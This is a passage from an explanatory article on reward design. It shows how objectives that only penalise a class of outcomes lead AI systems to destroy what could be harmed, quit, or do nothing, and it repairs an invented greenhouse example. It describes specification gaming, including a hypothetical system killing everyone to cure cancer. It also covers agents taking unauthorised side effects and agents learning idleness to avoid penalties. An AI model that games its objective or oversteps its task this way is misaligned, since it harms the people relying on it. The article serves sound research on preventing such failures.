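# Unintended side effects of objectives that penalise a class of outcomes

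## What a penalty on a class of outcomes tells a system to do

Designers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems often state a goal by naming something harmful for the system to reduce, such as pests in a greenhouse or insults in a chatbot's replies. They usually do this with a penalty, a formula that subtracts from the system's score each time the harmful thing occurs. The things it subtracts for make up the penalised class. An objective that penalises this class and rewards nothing else is a pure penalty. Pure penalties are easy to write, but a system can reduce the number of harmful things in many ways, and some of them destroy a great deal else, including members of the penalised class that do good. For example, a system can rid a greenhouse of insects by ripping out the plants.

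Researchers study this problem under the heading of side effects, which are changes that a system causes but its task did not require. Side effects may be harmful, neutral or beneficial, though much of the literature concentrates on harmful ones. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) defines negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the system's intended ones. It classifies them by properties such as severity, reversibility and whether they stop the system from finishing its task. Someone is likely to notice a side effect that stops the task, but designers have trouble identifying other side effects in advance, and the task's measure of success will not reveal them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which tested AI agents on office work with software tools, found unauthorised side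 effects in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal, across 11 leading models.

### Rewards, policies and optimality

The standard vocabulary for these problems comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system learns to act from numerical scores. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent (the system that makes the decisions) interacting with an environment (everything it acts upon). A state describes the situation at one moment, and an action is something the agent can do in that state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The reward function assigns a number to each state or action, and the agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, meaning the total averaged over chance outcomes.

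Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describe a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or, on a low battery, recharge. Each can earns 1 point. If the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot, it loses 3. Whether the robot should search on a low battery depends on how likely it is to run flat and how many cans it would find, and the reward function determines how much each counts. If the designer removed the point for each can but kept the loss of 3, the best possible total would be zero, and the robot could reach it by waiting forever.

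A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy has a higher expected total reward from any starting state. This definition does not depend on whether the designer would like the result. More than one policy can be optimal for the same reward function. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that every policy is optimal for a reward that is zero everywhere.

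A reward function can be thought of as a ranking. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, recommend checking a reward by comparing its ranking of outcomes with the ranking that people would give. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, give an example in which a self-driving car scores 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that arrives safely on nine trips in ten and crashes on the other has an expected score of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so this reward ranks it above staying parked, though most people would not. The three scores are in the right order, but the crash penalty would have to exceed 90 for staying parked to rank higher.

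Unless an agent can affect how long its task lasts, its best policy depends on which outcomes the reward function distinguishes and how large it makes the differences, not on whether the rewards are negative. Sutton and Barto set an exercise on this point. Suppose a task never ends and later rewards are discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 per step. Adding a constant *c* to every reward then adds *c* + γ*c* + γ²*c* + … = *c*/(1 − γ) to the value of every state under every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. When the agent can affect the task's length, adding a constant can change the best policy. A robot in a maze that loses 1 point per step does best to leave quickly, but if the designer adds 2 to every step, it does best to keep wandering inside.

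### A faulty reward and a faulty learner

When a trained system does damage, the cause may lie in the reward or in the learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes the two. A designer may write down the wrong objective, so that maximising it does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Or the designer may write down the right objective, and the system may still choose badly because its training data were poor or its model of the world too crude. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) offers a test for telling these cases apart. If an oracle supplied the optimal policy for the given reward, any side effects that still occurred would be due to the reward.

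Saisubramanian and colleagues describe one side effect that may come from the objective itself and another that came from missing knowledge. A self-driving car that speeds through puddles and soaks pedestrians may be acting optimally for a reward that measures travel time, in which case a better learner would soak them too. In Boston, self-driving cars stopped in front of seagulls that refused to move. The instruction not to hit obstacles was sound, but the cars lacked the knowledge that they could edge forward and startle the birds, which the engineers later supplied.

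Recent documents make the same distinction in different terms. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses "specification gaming" for behaviour that a flawed reward or flawed training data encourages, and "goal misgeneralization" for cases in which a system learns an unintended goal that happened to fit its training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example of goal misgeneralization. Researchers correctly rewarded an agent for collecting a coin, but the coin was always in the same place during training. When they moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The two causes can also combine, since a system that learns small exploits from a flawed reward may carry the habit into new situations.

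A penalty that backfires is a fault in the reward, so better learning does not fix it. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, argue that better learning can make the problem worse. When a reward is slightly wrong, a strong algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the one the designer intended. A weaker algorithm may miss that solution and end up closer to the intended one.

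### The task and everything around it

Why do designers so often get the reward wrong? Lindner and colleagues split it into two parts:

R(s) = R_task(s) + R_env(s)

Here *s* is the state. The task part covers the job, and the environment part covers how the system should behave in its surroundings whatever the job is. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a robot has to move a box across a room and a vase stands in its path. The task part covers moving the box, and the environment part covers not damaging the vase, the walls, the electrical sockets or anything else on the way.

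The task part is comparatively easy to get right, because the designer built the system for that job. The environment part has to cover everything else that could go wrong. A less obvious reason it is left incomplete, according to Shah and colleagues, is that the world already satisfies most of the designer's wishes about it. The vase is whole because the people who use the room have been walking round it, so nothing reminds the designer to write the rule down. Shah and colleagues compare this with the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI research. A formal description of an action has to state what the action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes, and the list of unchanged things is very long.

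Amodei and colleagues observe that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so a system may cause major disruption for even a tiny gain on its task. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driving reward that counts progress towards the destination but omits the passenger's comfort. The car may then learn to accelerate and jerk in ways that make the ride unpleasant. One response is to add an impact penalty, a general penalty on how much the system changes its environment.

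This gap is especially bad in pure penalties, because they can omit the reason for doing the task. Lindner and colleagues note that a task is often done for its consequences, and that a designer who rewards only its completion gives those consequences a value of zero. For example, a grower wants a low pest count only because pests eat the crop.

### An invented greenhouse

In this invented example, a greenhouse holds 100 plants, 40 aphids, which feed on the plants, and 10 bees, which pollinate them. The harvest is 70 units, plus 3 for each bee and minus 1 for each aphid. Without the plants, the harvest is 0. The grower installs an automatic system and gives it a pure penalty, a reward of minus 1 for each insect left in the greenhouse. The system can do one of four things.

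- It can do nothing.
- It can spray an insecticide, which kills all the bees and all but 2 of the aphids.
- It can release 6 ladybirds, which eat aphids until 4 are left and do not harm the bees.
- It can clear the greenhouse, plants and insects together.

| Action | Aphids | Bees | Ladybirds | Insects left | Reward | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | 10 | 0 | 50 | −50 | 60 |
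| Spray | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 68 |
| Release ladybirds | 4 | 10 | 6 | 20 | −20 | 96 |
| Clear the greenhouse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Clearing scores best under the penalty, followed by spraying, the ladybirds and doing nothing. The grower, who cares about the harvest, ranks the ladybirds first, followed by spraying, doing nothing and clearing. So the optimal action for the system is the worst one for the grower. Adding 50 points to the reward for every action would raise the rewards to 50 for clearing, 48 for spraying, 30 for the ladybirds and 0 for doing nothing, so clearing would still score highest.

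Muslimani and colleagues' Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures the disagreement by comparing two rankings pair by pair. Where there are no ties, it equals the number of pairs on which the rankings agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. The four greenhouse actions make six pairs. The penalty's ranking and the grower's agree on two of them, placing both spraying and ladybirds above doing nothing, and disagree on the other four, so the coefficient is (2 − 4)/6, or −1/3.

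That figure understates the danger in one respect, because an optimising system takes only the action it ranks highest. If the system could not remove plants, it would spray, and the grower would harvest 68 units, which is less than 96 but better than leaving the greenhouse alone. A system that could remove plants but searched too poorly to find that option would do equally well. Only a more capable system would lose the whole crop, which is the pattern that Krakovna and colleagues warn about.

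Published reward functions also contain such reversals. Knox and colleagues took nine from research on self-driving cars and used each to compare a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher score. Those functions gave too much weight to progress relative to harm, which is the opposite of the error in the greenhouse example, but comparing how the outcomes rank reveals both errors.

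Three separate faults in the objective produce the greenhouse result. First, it gives no reward for the crop, so the system loses no points by destroying it. Second, it counts useful insects as harm. Spraying improves the reward by 48 points, and 10 of those points come from killing the bees, which reduces the grower's harvest by 30 units. Third, the remedy belongs to the penalised class, so the system loses a point for each ladybird as soon as it is released. Under the ladybird policy, the system loses 20 points, of which 16 are for bees and ladybirds and only 4 are for pests.

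Fixing one fault in a penalty can leave others in place. If the grower rewrites the penalty so that only aphids count, the rewards become −40 for doing nothing, −2 for spraying, −4 for using ladybirds and 0 for clearing the greenhouse. Bees and ladybirds no longer count against the system, but clearing still scores highest because the crop is still worth nothing. Spraying still scores higher than using ladybirds because it leaves two fewer aphids. The death of the bees, which used to increase the reward, now has no effect on it.

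These mistakes are easy to spot when there are only four actions and the harvest from each is known. Real designers have no such table, and some evidence suggests that they struggle even with a lot of help. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners with advanced degrees to tune a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft on a pad. The researchers supplied all eight quantities the reward should depend on, along with video clips showing which landings an expert preferred, so the participants only had to choose the weights. Five participants saw the total reward their weights gave each clip, and systems trained on their final rewards landed on the pad 20% of the time on average. The other six also saw the alignment coefficient after every change, and their average was 63%. The groups were too small to be sure of the size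 of the gap, but the first group's low score suggests that designers who must also choose the quantities would struggle too.

Repairing an objective like the grower's takes a series of decisions, each affecting the ones after it. The designer first chooses what to reward beside the penalty, since without a positive task the system may fall into the inaction trap, where doing nothing useful is the easiest way to avoid a penalty. The designer then decides whether the system should prevent the harmful outcome wherever it arises or only avoid causing it. The next decisions are what belongs to the penalised class, and whether to weigh the penalty against the task, and how heavily, or set a fixed limit instead. For the parts of the environment that no one has listed, the designer has to decide how to limit other changes, how to specify what must survive, and how much room to leave for benefits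 that nobody foresaw. The same questions apply to the text that language models produce, which is harder to count than insects. For any system, someone then has to test what the finished objective damaged.

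## Keeping a positive task in the objective

A system can satisfy an objective that only penalises harm by destroying whatever could be harmed, by ending the process in which it loses points, or by doing nothing. None of these solves the problem the designer had in mind. Designers usually address this by putting a positive reward for the task back into the objective. How much that helps depends on what they reward and whether the system ever earns the reward.

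### Destroying whatever could suffer the harm

Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction to the risks of AI far more capable than people, gives the example of such a system with the goal of curing cancer. The goal favours plans that leave little cancer, remove it quickly and are likely to work. Developing medicines takes years and may fail. Killing everyone by launching the world's nuclear missiles scores better on all three criteria, because it would leave no cancer, take less than a day and almost certainly work.

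The number of cancer cases equals the number of people multiplied by the share of them who have cancer. In a population of a million where 1 person in 200 has cancer, there are 5,000 cases. A drug that cures nine patients in ten leaves 500, and killing the whole population leaves none. A designer who penalises cancer cases wants the system to lower the share, but the penalty depends only on the number of cases, which also falls to zero if the population does. The same is true of any harm that needs someone or something to suffer it. For example, a city could end road accidents by closing its roads.

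Alexander accepts that a system this capable would know that nobody wants cancer cured this way, but argues that knowing this would not change its goal. People know that their sex drive evolved because it led to reproduction, and they use contraception anyway. The FAQ predates modern language models, and an editor's note at the top says it is out of date on them. Someone who asks a current model in plain words to cure cancer can expect it to understand the request in the ordinary sense. Alexander's argument applies better to the score used in training, because training reinforces whatever raises that score, even if the system could explain what the designers meant.

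Another response is to keep the goal and forbid the system from killing anyone. Alexander expects a very capable system to look for a way around the rule, such as releasing a deadly virus and attributing the deaths to the virus. A prohibition removes only the plans it describes, whereas a reward for people being alive and well lowers the score of every plan that kills them, including plans the designer never thought of.

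Moral philosophers discussed an argument of the same form decades earlier. Karl Popper had proposed that ethics should demand the least avoidable suffering instead of the greatest happiness, a view now known as negative utilitarianism. R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, replied with the case of a ruler who has a weapon that can kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. If the ruler does not use it, people will suffer at least a little before they die naturally. Using it would therefore reduce suffering, so a doctrine that counts only suffering would require the ruler to use it. Smart thought this plainly wicked, and noted that a utilitarian who also counts happiness can explain why, since the weapon would destroy all the enjoyment those lives would have contained.

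Popper paired the negative principle with two others, which Smart summarised as "Tolerate the tolerant" and "No tyranny". These might forbid the ruler to act, much as a rule against killing might restrain the cancer system. Smart replied that anyone who took the reduction of suffering seriously would have to let it override the other two. Smart did grant that the negative principle has one practical advantage, since people agree more readily on evils than on goods. This may help explain why designers write penalties. A team can probably agree that a chatbot should not insult people long before it agrees on what makes a good reply.

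Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, traces the objection to Ingemar Hedenius, who published it in Swedish in 1955 against his own moral theory. Knutsson replies that counting happiness does not remove the problem. Traditional utilitarianism adds up well-being and subtracts suffering, so it implies that killing everyone would be right if the killer could replace them with new beings whose total is higher. For example, if the present population would have 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering (a total of 60), and its replacements would have 110 and 45 (a total of 65), traditional utilitarianism ranks the replacements higher. Negative utilitarianism ranks the present population above the replacements, who would suffer more, but ranks having neither above both. Knutsson finds killing to create more happiness harder to excuse than killing to prevent suffering, and concludes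 that such cases count at least as heavily against traditional utilitarianism as against negative utilitarianism.

Knutsson is comparing two moral theories, not defending the ruler, and a reader can reject both theories. For a designer, the replacement cases show the limit of adding a positive term to the objective. The term gives a system a reason to keep whatever produces the most reward, which may not be the people or things that exist now. A system rewarded for the number of healthy people has a reason to keep the world populated, but not necessarily with the same people. A designer can also change what the objective counts as bad. *Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry, 2023) does this for negative utilitarianism, basing value on needs instead of pleasure and pain so that the theory no longer requires the end of all sentient life.

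### Ending the process that costs points

A system that loses points at every step can stop the losses by ending the process. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a result of this kind for AIXI and related agents. AIXI is an idealised agent, too demanding for any real computer to run, that can learn any computable environment and always picks the action with the highest expected total reward. In AIXI's models of the world, the probabilities of everything the agent might observe next can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, after which it observes nothing and takes no actions. They show that the agent then behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of zero at every step.

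Suppose the agent knows its environment, and one of its actions leads to certain death. That action is worth 0. If no reward is ever negative and at least one other action is worth more than 0, the agent does better by staying alive. If every reward is negative, staying alive is always worth less than 0, so the agent chooses death. A designer who subtracts 1 from every reward, so that rewards range from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, therefore makes death the best outcome instead of the worst, even though the differences between rewards stay the same.

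For example, a system has a job with three steps and loses 1 point for each step it works. Before any step, it can switch itself off permanently, after which it neither gains nor loses points.

| Steps worked before switching off | Total at −1 per step | Total after adding 2 to each step worked | Total after adding 2 to all three steps, on or off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 5 |
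| 2 | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | −3 | 3 | 3 |

With the original rewards, the system scores highest by switching off at once. If the designer adds 2 to the reward for each step worked, the ranking of the options reverses, as it did for the robot in the maze, and the system scores highest by working as long as it can. If the designer also gives 2 points for each step the system spends switched off, every total is 6 higher than it was with the original rewards, so the original ranking returns.

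Neither version rewards the system for finishing the job. At −1 per step it quits, and at 1 per step it would drag out a job it could finish early. A reward for finishing works better, provided it exceeds the total penalty the system expects to incur along the way. With −1 per step and 5 points for finishing, a system that works all three steps ends with 2 points, which is better than quitting. With only 2 points for finishing, it would end with −1, so it would still quit.

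The sign of the rewards can matter even when death is only a possibility. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe an environment with two actions. The safe one gives 1 point. The risky one gives 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the agent receives anything. Later rewards count for less, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Always choosing the risky one is worth less, 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, because the chance that the interaction is still going also halves at each step. If both rewards become losses of the same size, the values become −1 and −2/3. The agent then does better with the risky action, even though its loss is twice as large, because it is likely to end the losses sooner.

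Hutter, who co-wrote both papers, has since questioned whether the missing probability represents death. Wyeth and Hutter argue that one can just as naturally treat it as ignorance about what happens next, and they know of no strong arguments that it tends to match an actual chance of dying. Their argument weakens the conclusions about how an agent like AIXI would regard its own death. The arithmetic of the three-step job does not depend on that interpretation and applies to any system whose rewards stop when its task ends.

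Experiments with imitation learning, in which a system learns by copying an expert, show the same effect. In one common method, a second network scores how closely the learner's behaviour resembles the expert's, and the designer converts that score into a reward. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compared always-positive rewards with always-negative ones. Agents with positive rewards failed to learn the task and kept every episode running until the time limit. Negative rewards worked well when finishing the task was the only way to end an episode. When episodes could also end in other ways, agents with negative rewards ended them sooner but succeeded less often than agents rewarded for expert-like actions and penalised for others.

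This bias can also make a method look better than it is. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for such methods, includes two tasks in which the agent can either move back and forth between two states until time runs out or enter a third state that ends the episode. The agent loses 1 point per step in one task and gains 1 point per step in the other. A method biased towards ending early does well in the first task and badly in the second, so a researcher who ran only the first could mistake the bias for skill.

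Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might deliberately use negative rewards so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable of doing so, before it became a danger to people. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a risk, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem. If the reward consists only of penalties, the agent has no reason to avoid damaging its surroundings as it destroys itself.

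### Doing nothing

Ordinary training can easily produce a system that does nothing, because doing nothing takes no unusual ability. Dorsa Sadigh, a Stanford researcher who studies how people and robots interact, told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that most people, if asked what they want from a self-driving car, would say "collision avoidance". In San Francisco, Sadigh had often been stuck behind a self-driving car that stalled in the street to avoid something like a plastic bag in the wind. A stationary car satisfies the demand to avoid collisions very well, although these cars also had destinations to reach, so their objectives were probably not pure penalties.

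Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, study this problem, which they call the inaction trap, in language models that act as agents, for example by telephoning a company to settle a customer's bill. Rewarding only the outcome does not teach an agent to follow rules such as calling only in business hours, and breaking such rules often makes success more likely. Their method, RLVP, keeps the outcome reward and adds a program that checks each action against fixed rules. The program subtracts a penalty λ for each action that breaks a rule and adds a credit β for each action that meets an obligation, such as checking a required condition before acting. Training rescales the outcome reward and the rule scores separately before combining them, so that neither dominates.

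A penalty is not safe on its own because of how these models learn. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average and discourages those below it. If every attempt fails, they all get the same outcome reward, so the model learns nothing from it. Suppose four attempts fail, with 3, 2, 1 and 0 violations, and the one with no violations did nothing at all. At 1 point per violation, the average score is −1.5. The idle attempt is 1.5 points above average, more than any other, so training pushes the model towards idleness. Now suppose the attempt with one violation had succeeded and earned 4 points. In a simplified version that adds rewards and penalties into one score, the four attempts would score −3, −2, 3 and 0, with an average of −0.5. The successful attempt would be 3.5 points above average and the idle one only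 0.5. An outcome reward therefore protects against idleness only if the model sometimes succeeds at the task.

Li and Shi tested a pure penalty on a 30-billion-parameter model learning to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The model lost points for steps that produced an error and gained nothing for progress or a finished proof. They trained it three times with different random seeds, and its success fell to essentially zero every time, since it could avoid errors by attempting no steps. Three reward schemes without a penalty kept working in every run. A scheme that combined the penalty with credit for progress collapsed in two runs and reached full success in the third. Because there were so few runs and the results varied so much, Li and Shi draw conclusions only about which schemes kept working, not about how much they differed.

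From this and other experiments they derive four design rules:

1. Penalise specific actions that a program can check, and never a lack of progress. The easiest way to avoid a penalty for unproductive steps is to take no steps.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act, and use the penalty only to shape how the system acts.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the action that complies with the rule. When Li and Shi removed the credit, the model learned to comply more slowly and less reliably.
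4. Make sure that the system can discover the compliant action and cannot fake it.

The fourth rule comes partly from a test in which a model had to read an access-control file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If the model skipped either step, the system reported success but wrote nothing. None of the reward schemes taught the model to take these steps, because it never tried them and so never earned credit for them. After a single scripted demonstration, it succeeded every time on new versions of the task.

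To test the danger of faking, Li and Shi replaced the fixed rules with the model's own judgement of whether it had complied. The model caught every violation, but about 6% of the cases it flagged were not violations, and task success stayed at zero. With the fixed rules, task success averaged 33% over three runs. The variation between those runs matches what one complete success and two complete failures would produce, so the evidence for better task success is weak.

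Rules that do not fit the task can still teach a model to avoid acting. On a simulated airline help desk, general rules such as "confirm before calling" led the model to stop using tools when doing so might break a rule, and training collapsed within a few rounds. Training with rules drawn from the airline's own policies did not collapse, but on average it did no better than training with the outcome reward alone.

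The main evidence that RLVP reduces harm in realistic work comes from TerminalBench, a benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks by typing commands into a working computer. The penalty applied to destructive commands, such as deleting a database. Over five runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, agents trained with RLVP committed 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 for agents trained on the outcome alone. They also issued about 13 productive commands per episode, compared with about 4, so they did not avoid violations simply by doing less.

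Task success was 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. Agents that fail about nine tasks in ten have little success to lose, so the experiment cannot show whether the penalty would make a capable agent less successful. Li and Shi acknowledge this limit. The average with the penalty was about a fifth lower, and a loss of that proportion would matter a great deal for an agent that usually succeeds. On simpler tasks that Li and Shi designed, success stayed high while violations fell almost to zero, but they have not tested the method on live telephone calls. Li, the lead author, works for Pine AI, which sells an assistant that makes such calls, and so has a commercial interest in the approach.

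Other recent work suggests that penalties can reduce performance even when a positive task remains in training. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, trained small language models to use office software, then tested them on an unfamiliar online shop. One group continued training only on examples of correct behaviour. Other groups spent half of their further training on pairs that showed a correct action and a wrong one to avoid. Success in the shop was 84% for the first group and 63% for a group whose training directly lowered the probability of the wrong actions. The penalised mistakes included making several single calls where one combined call would do, and success at adding several items to a shopping cart fell from 96% to 30%.

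The penalties did reduce some harm. A gentler method, which trains the model to prefer the right action over the wrong one, cut payments, cancellations and refunds made without the user's confirmation from 24 to 5 over 547 tasks, but the success rate was only 67%. These models learned from fixed examples rather than by trial and error, so the result does not directly contradict Li and Shi's. It does show that a model can avoid complete inaction and still fail many tasks.

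### Paying the greenhouse system for the harvest

The grower can now repair the greenhouse objective by rewarding the harvest and subtracting a penalty for each insect left:

reward = harvest − λ × insects left

With the penalty weight λ set at 1, the four actions score as follows.

| Action | Harvest | Insects left | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release ladybirds | 96 | 20 | 76 |
| Spray | 68 | 2 | 66 |
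| Do nothing | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Clear the greenhouse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward now ranks the actions exactly as the grower does, so the alignment coefficient rises from −1/3 to 1. Clearing the greenhouse still gets the best possible score on the penalty, but it loses the whole harvest and ranks last. Doing nothing is also a poor choice, because the system can earn much more by acting.

The harvest term corrects the ranking at this penalty weight, but the penalty still counts bees and ladybirds as harm. Releasing ladybirds produces 28 more units of harvest than spraying but scores only 10 points higher, and a heavier penalty could make spraying score higher again.

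The choice of positive reward matters as much as having one. Suppose the grower, worried that the system will rip out the crop, rewards it for each plant left standing instead of for the harvest. All 100 plants survive unless the system clears the greenhouse, so spraying would score 98, releasing ladybirds 80, doing nothing 50 and clearing 0. The system would therefore spray, killing the bees and leaving the grower with 68 units of harvest instead of 96. Counting plants does not measure this loss, because the lack of pollination reduces what the plants produce without killing them.

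## Choosing between preventing an outcome and not causing it

The greenhouse penalty has so far counted every insect, however it got there. It is an outcome-based penalty, which subtracts for each harmful outcome no matter who causes it. A causation-based penalty subtracts only for outcomes the system itself causes. The choice matters whenever other people can also cause the outcome.

Suppose the grower's neighbour keeps bees, and 30 of them fly in through the vents after the crop has flowered, too late to add to the harvest. The system has already released 6 ladybirds, and its score is the harvest minus 1 point for each insect the penalty counts. It can leave the bees alone, close the vents (which overheats the plants and reduces the harvest by 5 units) or poison the neighbour's hives. The outcome-based penalty counts every insect in the greenhouse, while the causation-based penalty counts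 only the ladybirds, because the system brought them in.

| Action | Harvest | Insects in greenhouse | Outcome-based reward | Causation-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the bees alone | 96 | 50 | 46 | 90 |
| Close the vents | 91 | 20 | 71 | 85 |
| Poison the hives | 96 | 20 | 76 | 90 |

Under the outcome-based penalty, the system scores highest by poisoning the hives. If the neighbour bought more bees, the system would gain by poisoning those too, or by stopping the neighbour from keeping bees at all. The causation-based penalty removes this incentive but gives the system no reason to spare the hives, since sparing them and poisoning them both score 90.

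The grower could protect the bees by subtracting a point for each dead one, but would again have to choose whether to count every death or only those the system causes. Suppose the neighbour is about to spray roses, not knowing that the spray will kill 30 bees. If every death counts, the system can avoid losing 30 points either by warning the neighbour or by locking the neighbour's shed. If only the deaths it causes count, it loses no points by staying silent, even though one message would save all 30 bees.

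### Clinginess

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, uses the word "clinginess" for a system's incentive to stop people and natural processes from changing the world. In *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, Turner traces it partly to penalties that treat people as objects. Under such a penalty, if someone smashes a vase, the system is penalised as if it had broken the vase itself. It can therefore avoid the penalty by keeping people away from vases.

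Turner shows that penalising a system only for what would not have happened if it had done nothing fails when people react to the system. Suppose the system pushes a vase to one side, and someone who could not have broken the vase in its old position decides to break it. The vase would be whole without the push, so the system is penalised for that person's decision. Turner's more elaborate method checks each step of a plan separately, comparing what follows if the system acts with what follows if it stops there. It penalises only effects that depend on the system's action and actually occur, so the system incurs no penalty for pushing a vase off a table and catching it.

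Turner concludes that this method solves clinginess but lets the system avoid the penalty by getting people to do damage for it, since other people's effects are not penalised. Preventing this would require a rule that distinguishes forcing someone to break a vase at gunpoint from doing something after which a person happens to break one. Turner doubts that any simple rule can make this distinction without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable.

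One commenter on the post questioned whether the dilemma is so strict. The commenter argued that immobilising people is a very large effect, so a penalty that includes people's reactions might instead lead a system to avoid influencing them unduly. Turner replied that it was unclear how to count immobilising people as an effect without creating new bad incentives. In a later post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner attributed the dilemma to measuring "effects on the world" at all, and proposed measuring changes in what the system can achieve.

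### Rights as goals and rights as limits

Moral philosophers have long argued over the same choice. Pomona College's *Nozick on Rights*, a set of teaching notes, illustrates it with a sheriff who can prevent a riot that would kill ten innocent people, but only by executing one innocent person. A penalty of 1 point for every innocent death gives −1 for the execution and −10 for the riot, so it favours the execution. Penalising only the deaths the sheriff causes changes the riot's score to 0, so the penalty then favours letting the riot happen.

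In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that rights are "side constraints", limits on what each person may do, rather than a goal to be served by keeping the total number of violations low. *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that one person therefore may not kill another even if doing so is the only way to stop a murderer from killing three. Nozick's reason is that each person has a separate life, so a gain to some people does not make up for a loss imposed on another.

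Critics find this paradoxical. If killing is wrong because death is bad, then three killings should be worse than one, and preventing the three should take priority over not committing the one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the paradox assumes that an action is wrong because of its bad results and that bad results to different people can be added together. Nozick rejects both assumptions, but the encyclopedia describes the argument for side constraints as suggestive, not compelling.

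Nozick's view also permits standing by. It gives people a right not to be attacked, but they have to acquire a right to be protected from attack separately, usually by contract. A bystander who has made no such agreement violates nobody's rights by doing nothing.

A causation-based penalty is weaker than a side constraint because a large enough task reward can outweigh it, and because it lets a system trade one of its own harms against another. For example, a system that expected to cause five deaths later could improve its score by causing one death now to avoid those five. The University of Virginia's *Nozick on Rights* (2019), a set of lecture slides, notes that a constraint forbids even this trade.

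### Measuring harm against what would have happened

A causation-based penalty needs a rule for deciding what the system caused. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, build one from a standard philosophical account, on which an action harms a person if the person would have been better off without it. They compare the person's actual utility (a number for how well off the person is) with the utility that a chosen default action would have produced:

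harm = max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)

The formula replaces negative differences with zero and then averages over the ways the case could have gone, so a benefit to one patient cannot cancel a harm to another.

Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% recover. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. They assume the allergy is unrelated to whether a patient would have recovered without treatment. With no treatment as the default, 100 patients would fare as follows.

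| Result | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover, and would have recovered untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 10 |

Both treatments raise the number of survivors from 50 to 80 out of 100. Treatment 2 saves 10 more patients than treatment 1 but kills 10 who would have lived. An objective that counts only survivors scores them equally, but according to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer treatment 1. If recovery is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm per patient is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Subtracting λ times the harm from the expected value of 0.8, with λ set at 1, gives treatment 1 a score of 0.8 and treatment 2 a score of 0.7.

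Recovery rates alone do not determine the harm. If everyone with the allergy would have died untreated, treatment 2 would harm nobody. If they would all have recovered untreated, it would harm 20 in every 100 patients by killing them. Its recovery rate would be 80% in both cases. Researchers cannot observe the same patient both with and without treatment, so the designer needs a model of how treatment and disease produce each result.

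Richens and colleagues also show how penalising bad results in general can hurt the person the penalty is meant to protect. Alice has invested $80 and expects $100 back, with a large chance of losses. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a certain $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant penalised for the variance of her return never chooses the certain $10. Once the penalty weight is high enough, it cancels her investment, because the penalty includes market swings the assistant did not cause. An assistant penalised for harm, with her original investment as the default, never cancels. It takes the certain $10 if the weight on harm exceeds about 12, but at lower weights it multiplies her investment by 20, so even with the right definition of harm, the weight must be high enough.

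### The theorem about objectives that ignore what would have happened

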